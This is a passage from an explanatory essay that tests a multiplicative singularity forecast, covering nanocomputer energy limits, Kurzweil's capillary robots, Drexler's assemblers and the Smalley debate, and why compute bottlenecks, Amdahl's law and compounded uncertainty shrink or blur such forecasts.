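Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) gives a more detailed design, called rod logic, for a computer that works with sliding rods a few atoms thick. A knob on one rod either blocks a second rod or lets it pass, so the position of the first rod controls the second, as one transistor controls another. Nobody has built such a computer, but Robert Freitas summarizes its estimated performance in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* as about 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt, with about 10¹² watts of heat per cubic metre of machinery.

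A cubic metre is a misleading unit here, since 10¹² watts is more than a quarter of the world's average electricity supply. Even one cubic centimetre would give off a megawatt. The speed of a practical machine depends on how much heat its owner can remove:

instructions per second = heat removed per second ÷ energy per instruction

At 10¹⁶ instructions per second for each watt, an instruction takes 10⁻¹⁶ joules. Drexler's water-cooled mug removes 15 million joules of heat a second, so it could run 1.5 × 10²³ instructions per second. Kurzweil estimates 10¹⁶ per second for a brain, so the mug would match about 15 million brains. The rods would fill only about 15 cubic centimetres, a small part of the mug. Cooling sets the limit, so using less energy per instruction would increase the speed, but packing the rods more tightly would not.

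Landauer's limit sets a minimum of 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules for each bit a computer erases. Merkle (1989), in *Energy dissipation per gate operation of 10⁻²⁴ joules*, put rod logic at about 10⁻²¹ joules per gate operation. This lower figure is consistent with the limit, which applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so it can in principle use less energy. Merkle also describes a proposed superconducting device that would use a thousandth as much energy as rod logic, but it would work only at four degrees above absolute zero, and refrigeration would add considerably to the total energy use.

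The limit is a severe test of Kurzweil's molecular computing. The table below shows the power needed to run his cubic inch of nanotube circuitry (10²⁴ calculations per second) and the new machines of 2045 (10³⁵) at full speed. The data-centre row uses the earlier figures for Colossus 2, and the third row assumes that an ordinary calculation erases about a thousand bits.

| Energy per calculation | Joules | Power for the cubic inch | Power for 10³⁵ per second |
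|---|---|---|---|
| AI data centre, 2026 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 700 gigawatts | 7 × 10²² watts |
| Rod logic | 10⁻¹⁶ | 100 megawatts | 10¹⁹ watts |
| Landauer's limit, 1,000 bits erased | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 3 megawatts | 3 × 10¹⁷ watts |
| Landauer's limit, 1 bit erased | 3 × 10⁻²¹ | 3 kilowatts | 3 × 10¹⁴ watts |

With rod logic, the computers bought in 2045 would need nearly sixty times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which is about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. If each calculation erased just one bit, they would still use about fifteen times as much energy as people now use for everything. Another trillion dollars a year would buy a little over two terawatts of electricity at five cents per kilowatt-hour. To run on that, each calculation would have to use less than a hundredth of Landauer's minimum for erasing a single bit.

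Kurzweil's book discusses reversible computing as a way around the limit. Merkle suggested that nearly reversible operation could cut rod logic's energy use at least a hundredfold, but after a hundredfold cut the machines would still need more than half of the Earth's sunlight. The 2045 calculation therefore depends on cheap nanotubes and on reversible computers far better than anyone had designed in detail.

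Assembly errors are easier to tolerate. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes Drexler's simplest machine for building with molecules, which has about 20 million atoms and tolerates one mistake in every 10⁸ operations. At that rate, if each atom takes one operation, about one machine in six would contain a fault. Drexler hoped that mature systems would make only one mistake in 10¹⁵ operations. Even then, a gram of diamond, which has 5 × 10²² atoms, would contain some 50 million faults. Computer designers could probably handle these faults by testing small parts and leaving out the bad ones, as chip-makers do now.

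### Robots in the capillaries

Drexler expected neurobiologists to study the brain with molecular machines the size of viruses. In Partisan Review (2000), Kurzweil proposed a larger project, in which billions of robots, each no bigger than a blood cell, would together travel through every capillary in the brain. They would record each nearby neuron, its connections and its chemical state, and send the results over a wireless network to computers outside the body. He said this would be feasible within thirty years, "conservatively put".

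Kurzweil based the date on a measured trend. He said engineers could already build flying sensors about a millimetre across, and that technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in length every decade. A red blood cell is about 8 micrometres wide, so a millimetre-sized device has to shrink 125-fold to match it. At his rate this takes 28 years, which gives 2028.

Kurzweil drew his trend from technology in general, but a robot needs more than small circuits. In December 2025, researchers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan reported programmable swimming robots measuring 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres. Kurzweil's rate would have shrunk his millimetre devices to about 12 micrometres by then. The robots also draw power from light, which would not work deep inside a head.

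Power would be a problem even for a robot of the right size. If ten billion robots may add one watt in total to the brain's own 20, each can use 100 picowatts (trillionths of a watt). Rod logic could run a million instructions per second on that, but at the efficiency of a 2026 data centre, a robot could run only about 150. So the scanning robots probably can't be built until computers are far more efficient, even though Kurzweil wanted to use the robots to find out what such computers should run.

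Communication is also difficult. An antenna works best with waves not much longer than itself. For a robot the size of a blood cell, these waves lie in the far infrared, which water absorbs within a fraction of a millimetre. The robots would have to relay messages to one another or use something like ultrasound. The amount of data is less of a problem. One byte for each of 10¹⁵ connections is a million gigabytes, which ten billion robots could send in a day at about ten bits per second each.

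The brain has roughly 600 kilometres of capillaries, so ten billion robots would mean one every 60 micrometres. Many capillaries are narrower than a red blood cell, which has to bend to get through. A stiff robot of the same size could get stuck, and enough blocked capillaries would amount to a stroke. Kurzweil was right that a scanner inside the head gets much closer than one outside, but the robots would still need a way to observe synapses less than a micrometre across from up to 20 micrometres away, through the capillary wall and the tissue behind it.

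### Factories that build factories

Drexler's assembler is a machine smaller than a bacterium that would build things by bringing reactive molecules together in a programmed order. In a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reproduces, he argues that its small size would make it fast. An arm fifty million times shorter than a human arm can move back and forth about fifty million times as often because it has less distance to travel. He considers a million movements per second slow for such an arm.

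A single assembler would still be too slow to make anything people could see. Chris Phoenix, in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, calculates that a machine placing a million atoms per second would need more than a billion years to build one gram. Drexler's solution was to have assemblers build more assemblers. An assembler that contains a billion atoms and places a million per second would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about 17 minutes, and both would then make further copies. After 46 doublings, or about thirteen hours, the assemblers would together weigh more than a gram. Twenty more doublings would take less than six hours and bring the total to over a tonne.

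In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) gives up free-floating replicators as needlessly complex and inefficient. He prefers a nanofactory, a desktop machine in which fixed devices make small parts and larger devices join them. He expects a 10-kilogram nanofactory to make 10 kilograms of products in a few hours or less. Raw materials would be the main cost, so a computer with a billion processors might cost about ten cents to produce.

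Such a factory could also make another factory. If that took ten hours, one nanofactory could become about 270 million in twelve days, and their daily output would outweigh the world's steel production. By comparison, the world economy, growing at 3% a year, takes 23 years to double. Ordinary factories can't reproduce like this because each needs machines, parts and skilled workers from hundreds of other places.

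The doubling would soon slow, because nanofactories need energy and raw materials. By the twelfth day they would be using more than five times as much material as the world's plastics industry produces. After that they could expand only as fast as people built chemical plants and power stations, unless the nanofactories made those too.

The important gain from nanotechnology for a singularity argument is probably the short delay between a design and a working machine. Without it, Drexler's fast engineers would spend most of their time waiting for parts. He accepts that experiments would still slow the engineers somewhat.

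### Drexler and Smalley

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought the assembler was impossible. He argued this in Scientific American in 2001 and in an exchange of letters with Drexler that Chemical & Engineering News published in 2003.

Smalley argued that a chemical reaction involves a dozen or so atoms around the place where the bond forms, and all of them affect the result. A machine that controlled each one would need many tiny fingers. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go. Smalley added that if Drexler relied on something like an enzyme instead, it would probably have to work in water, and could then make only the sort of thing that living cells make, not steel or silicon chips.

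Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. His machine would hold one reactive fragment on the end of a larger molecule, which would serve as a handle, and press it against the right place on the product. It wouldn't need to steer the neighbouring atoms separately, because their own bonds hold them in position. Cells already contain a machine without fingers, the ribosome, that follows genetic instructions to join amino acids into a protein.

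This is a good answer to the claim that molecular machines can't build precisely, but Smalley still has a strong case about materials. A ribosome joins a small set of similar molecules using the same reaction each time, with the help of water and ready-made parts from the rest of the cell. Nobody had shown a set of tools that could build a diamond machine in a vacuum, let alone make replacement tools. Pushing two molecules together often causes a reaction, but it may not be the one the designer wanted.

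By 2003, researchers had used the tip of a scanning microscope to carry out every step of a simple chemical reaction and to remove chosen hydrogen atoms from silicon, so it is hard to argue that positioning can never control chemistry. Smalley's assumption about water was also too strict, since some biological machinery works outside water. But the microscope experiments involved only a few reactions on carefully prepared surfaces, which is far short of a working factory.

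Drexler later wrote that Smalley had refuted only absurd ideas from the popular press. The Foresight Institute, which promotes molecular nanotechnology, says nobody has suggested a flaw in Drexler's analysis. Even if this is true, people may still be unable to find a way to make what the analysis describes.

### What the National Research Council decided

The US Congress requested an independent review, which the National Research Council published as *A Matter of Size* (2006). The council's committee examined the proposals in *Nanosystems* and declined to call them either feasible or impossible. The calculations used accepted science, but the committee found few experiments to check them against. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or energy efficiency of such factories.

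The committee also explained that better calculations wouldn't settle the matter, because a computer model can show that a structure would be stable once it existed but not how to build it. Many of Drexler's parts require tools that only similar tools could make. The committee compared this work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets, visionary engineering done long before anyone could test it. It recommended funding experiments that would connect the theory to something people could build.

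Drexler welcomed the report as an informed judgment after twenty years. He had some reason to be pleased, because the committee had taken his work seriously and found no law of physics that ruled it out. But estimating N requires the figures that the committee called unpredictable.

### What exists in 2026

The everyday meaning of "nanotechnology" is so broad that the field looks further along than it is. According to The New Atlantis' *Assessing the Nanotech Revolution*, Congress wanted to support molecular manufacturing, but nearly all the federal money went to more ordinary research on small things. The useful test for the formula is whether a machine can follow instructions to build many different objects with every atom in its intended place.

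| Technology | What people can do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making | Mass-produce billions of transistors | Control of individual atoms |
| Scanning probes | Place single atoms at chosen sites in silicon | Speed, and more than a few kinds of reaction |
| Synthetic molecular machines | Make motors, shuttles and simple assembly lines | General programming and large products |
| Protein and DNA design | Design large molecules that fold into chosen shapes | Stiff, dry materials and control of each step |

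Chip-making has advanced the most. TSMC, the largest contract chip-maker, began mass production of its "2-nanometre" chips in late 2025, though 2-nanometre is a product name and the narrowest wires on such chips are about 10 nanometres wide, or some fifty atoms. The National Research Council started from 90-nanometre wires in 2006 and calculated that factories would work at the atomic scale in about forty years if sizes kept halving every five years. At that rate, wires would have reached 5.6 nanometres by 2026, so the industry is roughly one halving behind.

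Scanning probes can work at the scale of single atoms, but only slowly. An Australian group placed individual phosphorus atoms in silicon in the early 2000s, then made a single-atom transistor in 2012 and a small quantum processor in 2025. Specialists make these devices a few at a time.

Some early work resembled Drexler's mechanical computers. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* describes how a team at IBM in Zurich moved spherical carbon molecules along a copper surface in 1996, like the beads of an abacus. Chemists have since built molecular motors, and three of them won the 2016 Nobel Prize for this work. In 2013 a group in Manchester made a molecular machine that joins a few amino acids in a set order. The machine is a small-scale assembler, though far slower and less versatile than a ribosome.

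Protein design has come closest to following Drexler's plan. In *Molecular engineering*, Drexler (1981) proposed that scientists learn to design proteins and then use them to build more capable molecular machines. Protein design now works well enough that it earned David Baker a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But most of its users want medicines, enzymes and sensors, and the next stage of Drexler's plan hasn't followed.

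Neglect may explain part of this, since few laboratories have had money to work on assemblers. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, an early enthusiast, doubts that it explains everything. He has kept an online page called *Nanotechnology* since 1995, and in July 2026 he wrote that molecular technology keeps improving but has not developed the way Drexler proposed. He points out that even people Drexler inspired have ended up using wet, random, chemical methods. Their choices are better evidence than a critic's argument, because they wanted the original idea to work.

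### Dates without a trend

People who expected molecular manufacturing have usually put it ten to thirty years away.

| Forecast | What was due | When | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1997 | Products built molecule by molecule | "A few decades" | Models that break no physical law |
| Kurzweil, 2000 | Scanning robots in capillaries | By 2030 | Shrinking of technology in general |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Table-top factories | 2020s | Extension of the same trends |
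| Kurzweil, 2006 | Cheap assembly of large objects | About 2026 | A "roadmap" from early applications |
| National Research Council, 2006 | Atomic-scale lithography | About 2046 | Halving of chip features, if it continued |

Merkle's estimate comes from MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World*, and Kurzweil's 2006 estimate comes from his endorsement of the anniversary edition of Drexler's book. An undated Semiconductor Digest article, *Making sense of the molecular machine shop*, describes nanofactories as "probably a decade or so away". Only the National Research Council's forecast, which was for finer chips, extrapolated from measurements of the thing being forecast.

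Drexler was more careful about dates, writing in 1986 only that the decisive breakthroughs in AI were years away. He thought genuine AI could not be firmly projected because it would need new science, but he was confident that engineers could build assemblers through protein design. So far, AI has advanced much further than assemblers.

In 2006 he suggested that molecular manufacturing might come sooner than most people expected. DNA technology and microelectronics had improved more than a billionfold in fifty years, and he thought the developments leading to nanofactories would advance at the same pace. A billionfold gain in fifty years is a doubling every twenty months. But DNA technology and microelectronics already worked, if poorly, at the start of those fifty years.

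In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) criticizes believers in the singularity for assuming that nanotechnology will extend Moore's law and then applying the same curve to nanotechnology itself. Chip-makers adopted the law as a plan and spent huge sums to keep to it, but even they weren't sure that nanotechnology could extend it.

Calculating a doubling time requires at least two nonzero measurements of the same quantity. The output of general-purpose assemblers was zero in 1986 and is still zero in 2026, so it has no measurable doubling time. Researchers can track the field's progress through related quantities, such as the number of atoms a probe places in an hour or the size of the largest designed protein, but nobody knows what level of either is enough for a working assembler.

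A forecaster who still wants a number could estimate the chance p of a breakthrough in any one year. The chance of at least one breakthrough in T years is then 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ. Between 2026 and 2045, a yearly chance of 2% gives about 32%, and 5% gives about 62%. Both yearly chances are guesses, but they allow for the possibility that nobody builds an assembler by 2045, in which case the nanotechnology factor in the formula is 1 and leaves the result unchanged.

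## When the factors may be multiplied and when they may not

Even if an assembler made computers a million times faster, it might be wrong to include that million in the product. H may already include the speedup, or computer speed may no longer be what limits progress. Multiplying the factors assumes that each gain multiplies the effect of the others, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

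Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, describes three innovations that do multiply. A better sorting algorithm gets the same result with half the computation. A simpler kind of processor, known as RISC, gets twice the computation from the same number of gates. A kind of circuit called CMOS fits twice as many gates into the same space. A computer with all three gets eight times as many results from the same space:

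results per unit of space = results per computation × computations per gate × gates per unit of space

The multiplication works because the units cancel, each innovation has the same effect with or without the others, and the output is proportional to each input. Moravec warns that this is often untrue, since new knowledge can make older knowledge obsolete or dilute its effect. For example, a faster way of sorting doesn't help a programmer who has found a method that needs no sorting.

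Linear programming software, which looks for the best plan under constraints such as budgets and factory capacities, provides a measured example. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), better algorithms made this software nine times faster between about 2001 and 2020, while hardware became about 20 times faster, for a total speedup of 180. For harder problems, in which some quantities must be whole numbers, algorithms contributed a factor of 50 and hardware a factor of 20, for a total of 1,000. The gains multiply because the time a problem takes is the number of operations it needs divided by the number the machine performs per second. Better algorithms reduce the first number, and better hardware raises the second.

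One can test whether gains from software and hardware are independent by running old and new software on both old and new machines, then checking whether the combined gain equals the product of the separate ones. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020) compared two of these combinations, old programs on new computers and new programs on 20-year-old computers, on problems in formal logic. It found that better algorithms mattered at least as much as better hardware. But the paper cautions that nobody can separate the two entirely, because programmers write for the features of new chips and chip designers respond to the needs of popular algorithms.

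### Counting the same gain twice

Consider an invented forecast. Thirty years of Moore's law, with a doubling every eighteen months, gives an H of 10⁶. The forecaster adds an S of 10³ for reverse engineering the brain and an N of 10⁶ for nanocomputers, which is Drexler's million. The product is 10¹⁵, and the forecaster announces that machines will soon have a million billion times today's power. An audit shrinks this quickly:

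| What the auditor finds | H | S | N | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast as announced | 10⁶ | 10³ | 10⁶ | 10¹⁵ |
| Nanocomputers are what keeps the trend going | 10⁶ | 10³ | 1 | 10⁹ |
| The forecast also rates a brain at 10¹⁶ cps | 10⁶ | 1 | 1 | 10⁶ |

If the forecaster expects nanocomputers to take over when ordinary chips stop improving, the 10⁶ in H already includes the gain from nanocomputers. The S of 10³ is left out because rating a brain at 10¹⁶ cps instead of 10¹⁹, as in Kurzweil's calculation, already includes the thousandfold saving.

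The two mistakes together inflate the result by a factor of a billion, or about thirty doublings. A forecaster who turned the product into a date could therefore be about 45 years too early.

N can stay in the formula if it measures only the improvement that comes after H. Suppose ordinary chips improve a thousandfold over fifteen years and then stop, and somebody builds a nanocomputer a million times faster than the last of them. The total gain is then 10³ × 10⁶ = 10⁹. Drexler's million can't serve as this N because it compares an electronic brain with a biological one.

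### When one gain depends on the size of another

Multiplying separately measured gains can overstate their combined effect if the gains are not independent. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without various improvements from the past decade, and measured how much less computation a model needed to reach the same accuracy with each one. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that all the improvements together would reduce computation by a factor of 21.7, almost three times the measured factor of 7.9.

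The researchers also found that which improvement helps most depends on how much computation developers have. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs, networks that process text one word at a time. Developers then switched to transformers, the design behind today's large models. In the experiments, a transformer needed about 1/8 as much computation as an LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 1/29 as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the amounts of computation available in 2023, the researchers estimated that a transformer would need about 1/350 as much.

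This makes S depend on H. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, while computing budgets grew by about seven orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues can account for about a 3,400-fold gain at 2023 budgets. They think the gain could be as little as 20-fold for a small budget of 10¹⁶ operations. A forecaster who expects a shortage of chips or electricity therefore has to lower S as well as H. The largest network in these experiments had only 29 million adjustable values, so the numbers for 2023 are much less certain than the threefold exaggeration, which the researchers measured directly.

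*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows the same problem with a simple model, in which a system's capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the computation used to train it:

capability = k × log(computation) + b

If better algorithms raise b, the whole line moves up, which has the same effect as multiplying every developer's computation by a fixed number, so H and S may be multiplied. If they raise k, the line gets steeper and the effect grows with the amount of computation. For example, suppose a new method makes the line 10% steeper, and the old and new lines cross at 10¹⁶ operations. The method then has the same effect as multiplying computation by 2.5 for a developer with 10²⁰ operations, and by ten for one with 10²⁶.

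The choice of baseline can matter even more than the budget. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same efficient design. Their algorithmic efficiency improves by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays constant at twice the baseline when measured against an ordinary transformer. Both measurements are correct, but a forecaster who extrapolates the first will predict gains that nobody using current methods would notice.

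### Stages that have to wait

The order of the factors doesn't change their product, but engineering steps often have to happen in a particular sequence. Kurzweil's brain-scanning robots, for example, would need far more efficient computers than we have now, so the computers must come first, followed by the robots, the scans, the models of the brain and the software.

Suppose the computers take 15 years, the robots 10, the scans 5 and the models 10. If four teams could work side by side, everything would be ready in 15 years, but if each team has to wait for the one before, it takes 40. The robots can be five years late without affecting the finish date when the teams work side by side, but when they work one after another, a delay in any stage postpones all the later ones.

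The product is also smaller if one factor can't start growing until another is ready. Suppose brain research makes software ten times more effective every decade, so that S reaches 1,000 in thirty years. If the research needs robots that aren't ready until year 25, it has only five years, and S reaches only about 3. A forecaster could justify the figure of 1,000 by showing that researchers don't need the robots, perhaps because they can learn enough from slices of dead brains.

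### The part that doesn't speed up

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a job that the processors can share. The note *Amdahl's Law* gives the usual formula, which works for any job with a part that stays slow:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

The overall speed-up is 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N), where s is the share of the original time spent on the slow part and N (not nanotechnology here) is how many times faster the rest becomes. Suppose physical experiments take up a tenth of research time and can't go any faster, while thinking becomes a million times faster. The speed-up is then 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.0000009), or almost exactly ten.

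| Thinking becomes faster by | Experiments take half the time | A tenth | A hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1.8× | 5.3× | 9.2× |
| 100× | 2.0× | 9.2× | 50× |
| 1,000× | 2.0× | 9.9× | 91× |
| 1,000,000× | 2.0× | 10× | 100× |

If experiments originally took a tenth of a project's time and thinking is now a hundred times faster, shortening the experiments by a tenth saves more time than any further increase in thinking speed. In Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, thinking is a much smaller part of the work. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, doing them a hundred times faster saves just under 5%. The rest of the time goes on experiments, peer review and other steps that AI has hardly changed.

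The weakness of Amdahl's formula is that it treats s as fixed. Scientists who could think a million times faster could plan each experiment more carefully, learn more from the results and replace some experiments with simulations. For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), the research group Forethought asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine replacing each employee with 30 digital copies that each thought 30 times faster than a person. This would multiply the amount of thinking by 900. The report concludes that progress wouldn't rise by the same factor, because computing power for experiments would probably become the bottleneck, but that the extra thinking could probably get considerably more out of the same computing power.

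Economists have a formula that allows for different amounts of substitution:

output = (a × Cᵖ + (1 − a) × Eᵖ)^(1/p)

C is the amount of thinking compared with today, E is the amount of experimental work, and a is the weight given to thinking. p describes how easily each can replace the other. Setting p to −1 gives Amdahl's law. The next table shows output if thinking grows a millionfold, experimental work stays the same and a is 0.7.

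| How thinking and experiments combine | p | Growth in output |
|---|---|---|
| Either can fully replace the other | 1 | 700,000× |
| Each makes the other more productive | close to 0 | 16,000× |
| Amdahl's law | −1 | 3.3× |
| The scarcest input sets the pace | −∞ | 1× |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the second row. When p is close to 0, output becomes C⁰·⁷ × E⁰·³, a product whose exponents weaken each factor. The 0.7 comes from labour's share of American research spending, which is about 70%. This is reasonable evidence about small changes but much weaker evidence about a millionfold change, because almost any smooth formula looks like this one close to the current mix of labour and equipment.

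When p is below zero, extra thinking eventually stops helping. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calls this a hard bottleneck. Whether AI research has one is an open question. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used company data to estimate how well researchers' work can replace computing power. The two replace each other easily in its main model, but hardly at all in an alternative model that allows for the rising cost of experiments at the largest scale. The alternative model puts AI research close to the bottom row of the table. The paper acknowledges that its data are limited. The choice between its models matters far more than the precise value of H or S.

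When the scarcest input limits progress, a forecaster should use the minimum of the factors instead of their product. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives a rule of this kind for AI systems that do AI research. Such systems can improve by becoming able to do more of the tasks, or by getting more work out of each computer on the tasks they already do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, while if only the range of tasks grows, the same computers must be spread over more work. In the model, the slower kind of improvement therefore determines how fast research accelerates in the long run.

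Coordination can also be the scarcest input. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of doubling a factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to try out some changes before they could design the next ones. A million automated researchers would have the same problem, and would also have to avoid repeating each other's work. Trammell expects better tools to raise the number of researchers who can usefully work at once, perhaps very quickly, but notes that almost nobody has measured how fast this number grows.

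### Late software and abundant hardware

The scarcest input can change suddenly. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines an argument that it attributes to Moravec, Vinge and others. According to this argument, computers more powerful than a brain will be cheap within several decades, the software for human-level AI would probably follow within two decades, and human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060.

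Sandberg writes in his summary of the talk *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) that critics usually attack the step from hardware to software, and he thinks they have a point. Hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved nearly as much. He suggests that AI depends on rare insights and on experiments that must be done in sequence, so ten thousand people working for one year would probably not achieve more than a thousand people working for ten years.

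Shulman and Sandberg argue that slow progress in software is a reason to expect a more abrupt singularity. If the software comes early, the first human-level AI will need the largest computer its developers can afford. They will have no computing power left for more copies, so their AI workforce can grow only as fast as they get better hardware. If the software comes late, hardware will already have improved enough to run many copies. Suppose the developers' largest computer can match one brain in 2030 and its speed doubles every two years. If the software arrives in 2050, they could run about a thousand copies on the first day. If it arrives in 2070, they could run about a million.

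In the three-factor formula, S is 0 for decades and then becomes 1, at which point G jumps from 0 to the value H has reached. The jump is larger the later this happens. Sandberg concludes that it is hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth singularity.

That conclusion depends on the software arriving all at once. If it improves a little every year, people will use their spare hardware to run each new version, and there won't be a large surplus left when the last one arrives. AI has developed more like this since 2010, with companies using faster computers to train better systems every year.

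But training can also create a surplus of computing power, even when the software comes early. xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4. If this took a hundred days, its computers performed about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, enough for 60,000 brains on Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ per brain. Developers who trained a human-level AI with that much computing power, and needed no more than 10¹⁵ operations per second to run each copy, could start 60,000 copies as soon as training ended. So an early singularity might not be as soft as Shulman and Sandberg expected.

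### Faster, more numerous or more intelligent

Sandberg's summary assumes that an AI's effective intelligence is proportional to its hardware, whether its owners use the hardware to run it faster, make more copies or give it greater intellectual power. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, distinguishes these gains. He observes that people are more intelligent than dogs, not just faster, and imagines a society of intelligent programs in a virtual world. If a faster computer speeds up the programs and their world equally, the inhabitants notice no change. An outside observer sees more happen per hour, but no inhabitant has become more intelligent. If the computer runs more programs instead, the society may produce more inventions, but each member is only as intelligent as before.

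Economic models of research often ignore this difference. According to Tadepalli, the standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible. Trammell adds that copies of one AI tend to share the same biases, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did.

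Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) accepts one multiplication of this kind. The amount of work AI systems can do equals the available computing power multiplied by the work they get out of each unit of it. The multiplication is valid because the units cancel, but the essay notes that a model based on it describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence.

In chess, where people do use more computation to get better decisions, exponential growth in computing power has produced steady, linear growth in playing strength. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected the results of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. They measured strength in Elo points, a rating system in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the results of their games. Each tenfold increase in computing power went with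 a gain of 242 points, so a millionfold increase would add about 1,450.

The number of possible positions in a game multiplies with every move. If each player always had ten moves to choose from, looking four moves ahead would mean checking 10,000 positions and looking six moves ahead would mean checking a million, so a computer a hundred times faster could search only two moves further in the same time.

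The choice of unit affects how disappointing this looks. A lead of 242 points means a player can expect to score about four points for every one the opponent scores, and a lead of 1,450 means about 4,300 to one. Measured by this ratio, chess strength grows exponentially, but more slowly than computing power, and a million times more computation does not make a program a million times better in either unit.

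Thompson and colleagues found similar patterns in weather forecasting and oil drilling. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with an improvement of a third of a degree in three-day weather forecasts, and with a rise of 43 percentage points in the success rate of BP's oil drilling. The drilling gain can't repeat over three tenfold increases, because it would total 129 points and a success rate can't exceed 100%.

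These figures are correlations, and software probably accounts for some of the improvement. Thompson and colleagues mention a study of a modern chess program running on a single personal computer from 1994. The program would have played at the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, several years before IBM's Deep Blue did with vastly more computing power.

The Deep Blue team used such a relationship well. When its members planned the hardware they needed to beat Kasparov, they estimated that a computer ten times faster would gain 200 rating points, and they worked out how much speed they needed from that. They didn't assume that it would be ten times better. Forecasters of a singularity have no similar way to convert computing power into the ability to do science.

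Intelligence may also have a ceiling. In noughts and crosses, a perfect player never loses, and more computation can't improve on that. Chess has a perfect strategy too, although nobody can compute it. Hutter shows that the same progress can look like approaching a ceiling or like an explosion, depending on the scale. Suppose a program's intelligence is I, with 1 as the maximum. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 is a gain of 10%. But if we measure intelligence as 1 ÷ (1 − I), the same program goes from 10 to 100, and its score grows without limit as I approaches 1. Hutter considers the first scale more plausible for chess. He doubts that people are close to the ceiling in the real world, though he can't rule it out.

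### How uncertain a product is

Even where multiplication is correct, it combines the errors in each factor along with the gains. Suppose H, S and N are each uncertain by 1.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 30 either way. If the errors are independent, some of them will partly cancel, and the uncertainty in the product is

√(1.5² + 1.5² + 1.5²) = 2.6 orders of magnitude

If each of the three factors is uncertain by 1.5 orders of magnitude and the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 400 either way. With a doubling time of eighteen months, that moves the date by about thirteen years in each direction. But the errors may not be independent, especially if one enthusiastic forecaster chose all three numbers. If every factor is too high by 1.5 orders of magnitude, the product is too high by 4.5 orders, and the date is 22 years too early.

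Averages are even less reliable. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an uncertainty of 2.6 orders of magnitude makes the average value of G about 60 million times larger than the median. A few extremely unlikely but enormous outcomes account for nearly all of that average. Readers can therefore learn very little from an "expected gain" unless the forecaster says whether it is the average or the median.

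*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) gives an example from astronomy, where the number of alien civilizations is estimated by multiplying a long chain of factors. In its simplified version, the best guess for each factor is 0.1 and their product is one in a billion. With so many stars, an empty galaxy then looks practically impossible. But if each factor is allowed to vary, there is a reasonable chance that a few of them are tiny, and an empty galaxy becomes quite plausible. Multiplying the best guesses underestimated its probability by more than 42 orders of magnitude. In a singularity formula, a best guess of 1,000 for N similarly leaves out the possibility that nobody ever builds an assembler.

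A milder form of this appears in Tadepalli's estimate of whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more computers or human researchers. His model requires improvements in the range of tasks and in efficiency to each score above 1. His best estimates were both above that threshold, at 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. But when he ran the model many times with values drawn from the whole range of uncertainty, acceleration occurred in only 49% of the runs.

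If all the technologies have to succeed, their probabilities multiply as well. Suppose the chance of being ready by a certain date is 0.8 for hardware, 0.5 for software based on the brain and 0.3 for nanotechnology. The chance that all three are ready is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.12. The combination is unlikely even though two of the three technologies are each at least as likely as not to be ready.

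Supporters can reply that there is more than one way to reach the goal. Hutter lists several routes to intelligent software, including copying brains, programs that learn from experience and artificial evolution. If a second route also has a chance of 0.5 and doesn't depend on the first, the chance that at least one works is 0.75. If ordinary chips are also good enough to make nanotechnology unnecessary, the joint chance rises from 0.12 to 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Success in one field can also help another. If intelligent software would raise the chance of nanotechnology from 0.3 to 0.6, the original joint chance becomes 0.24.

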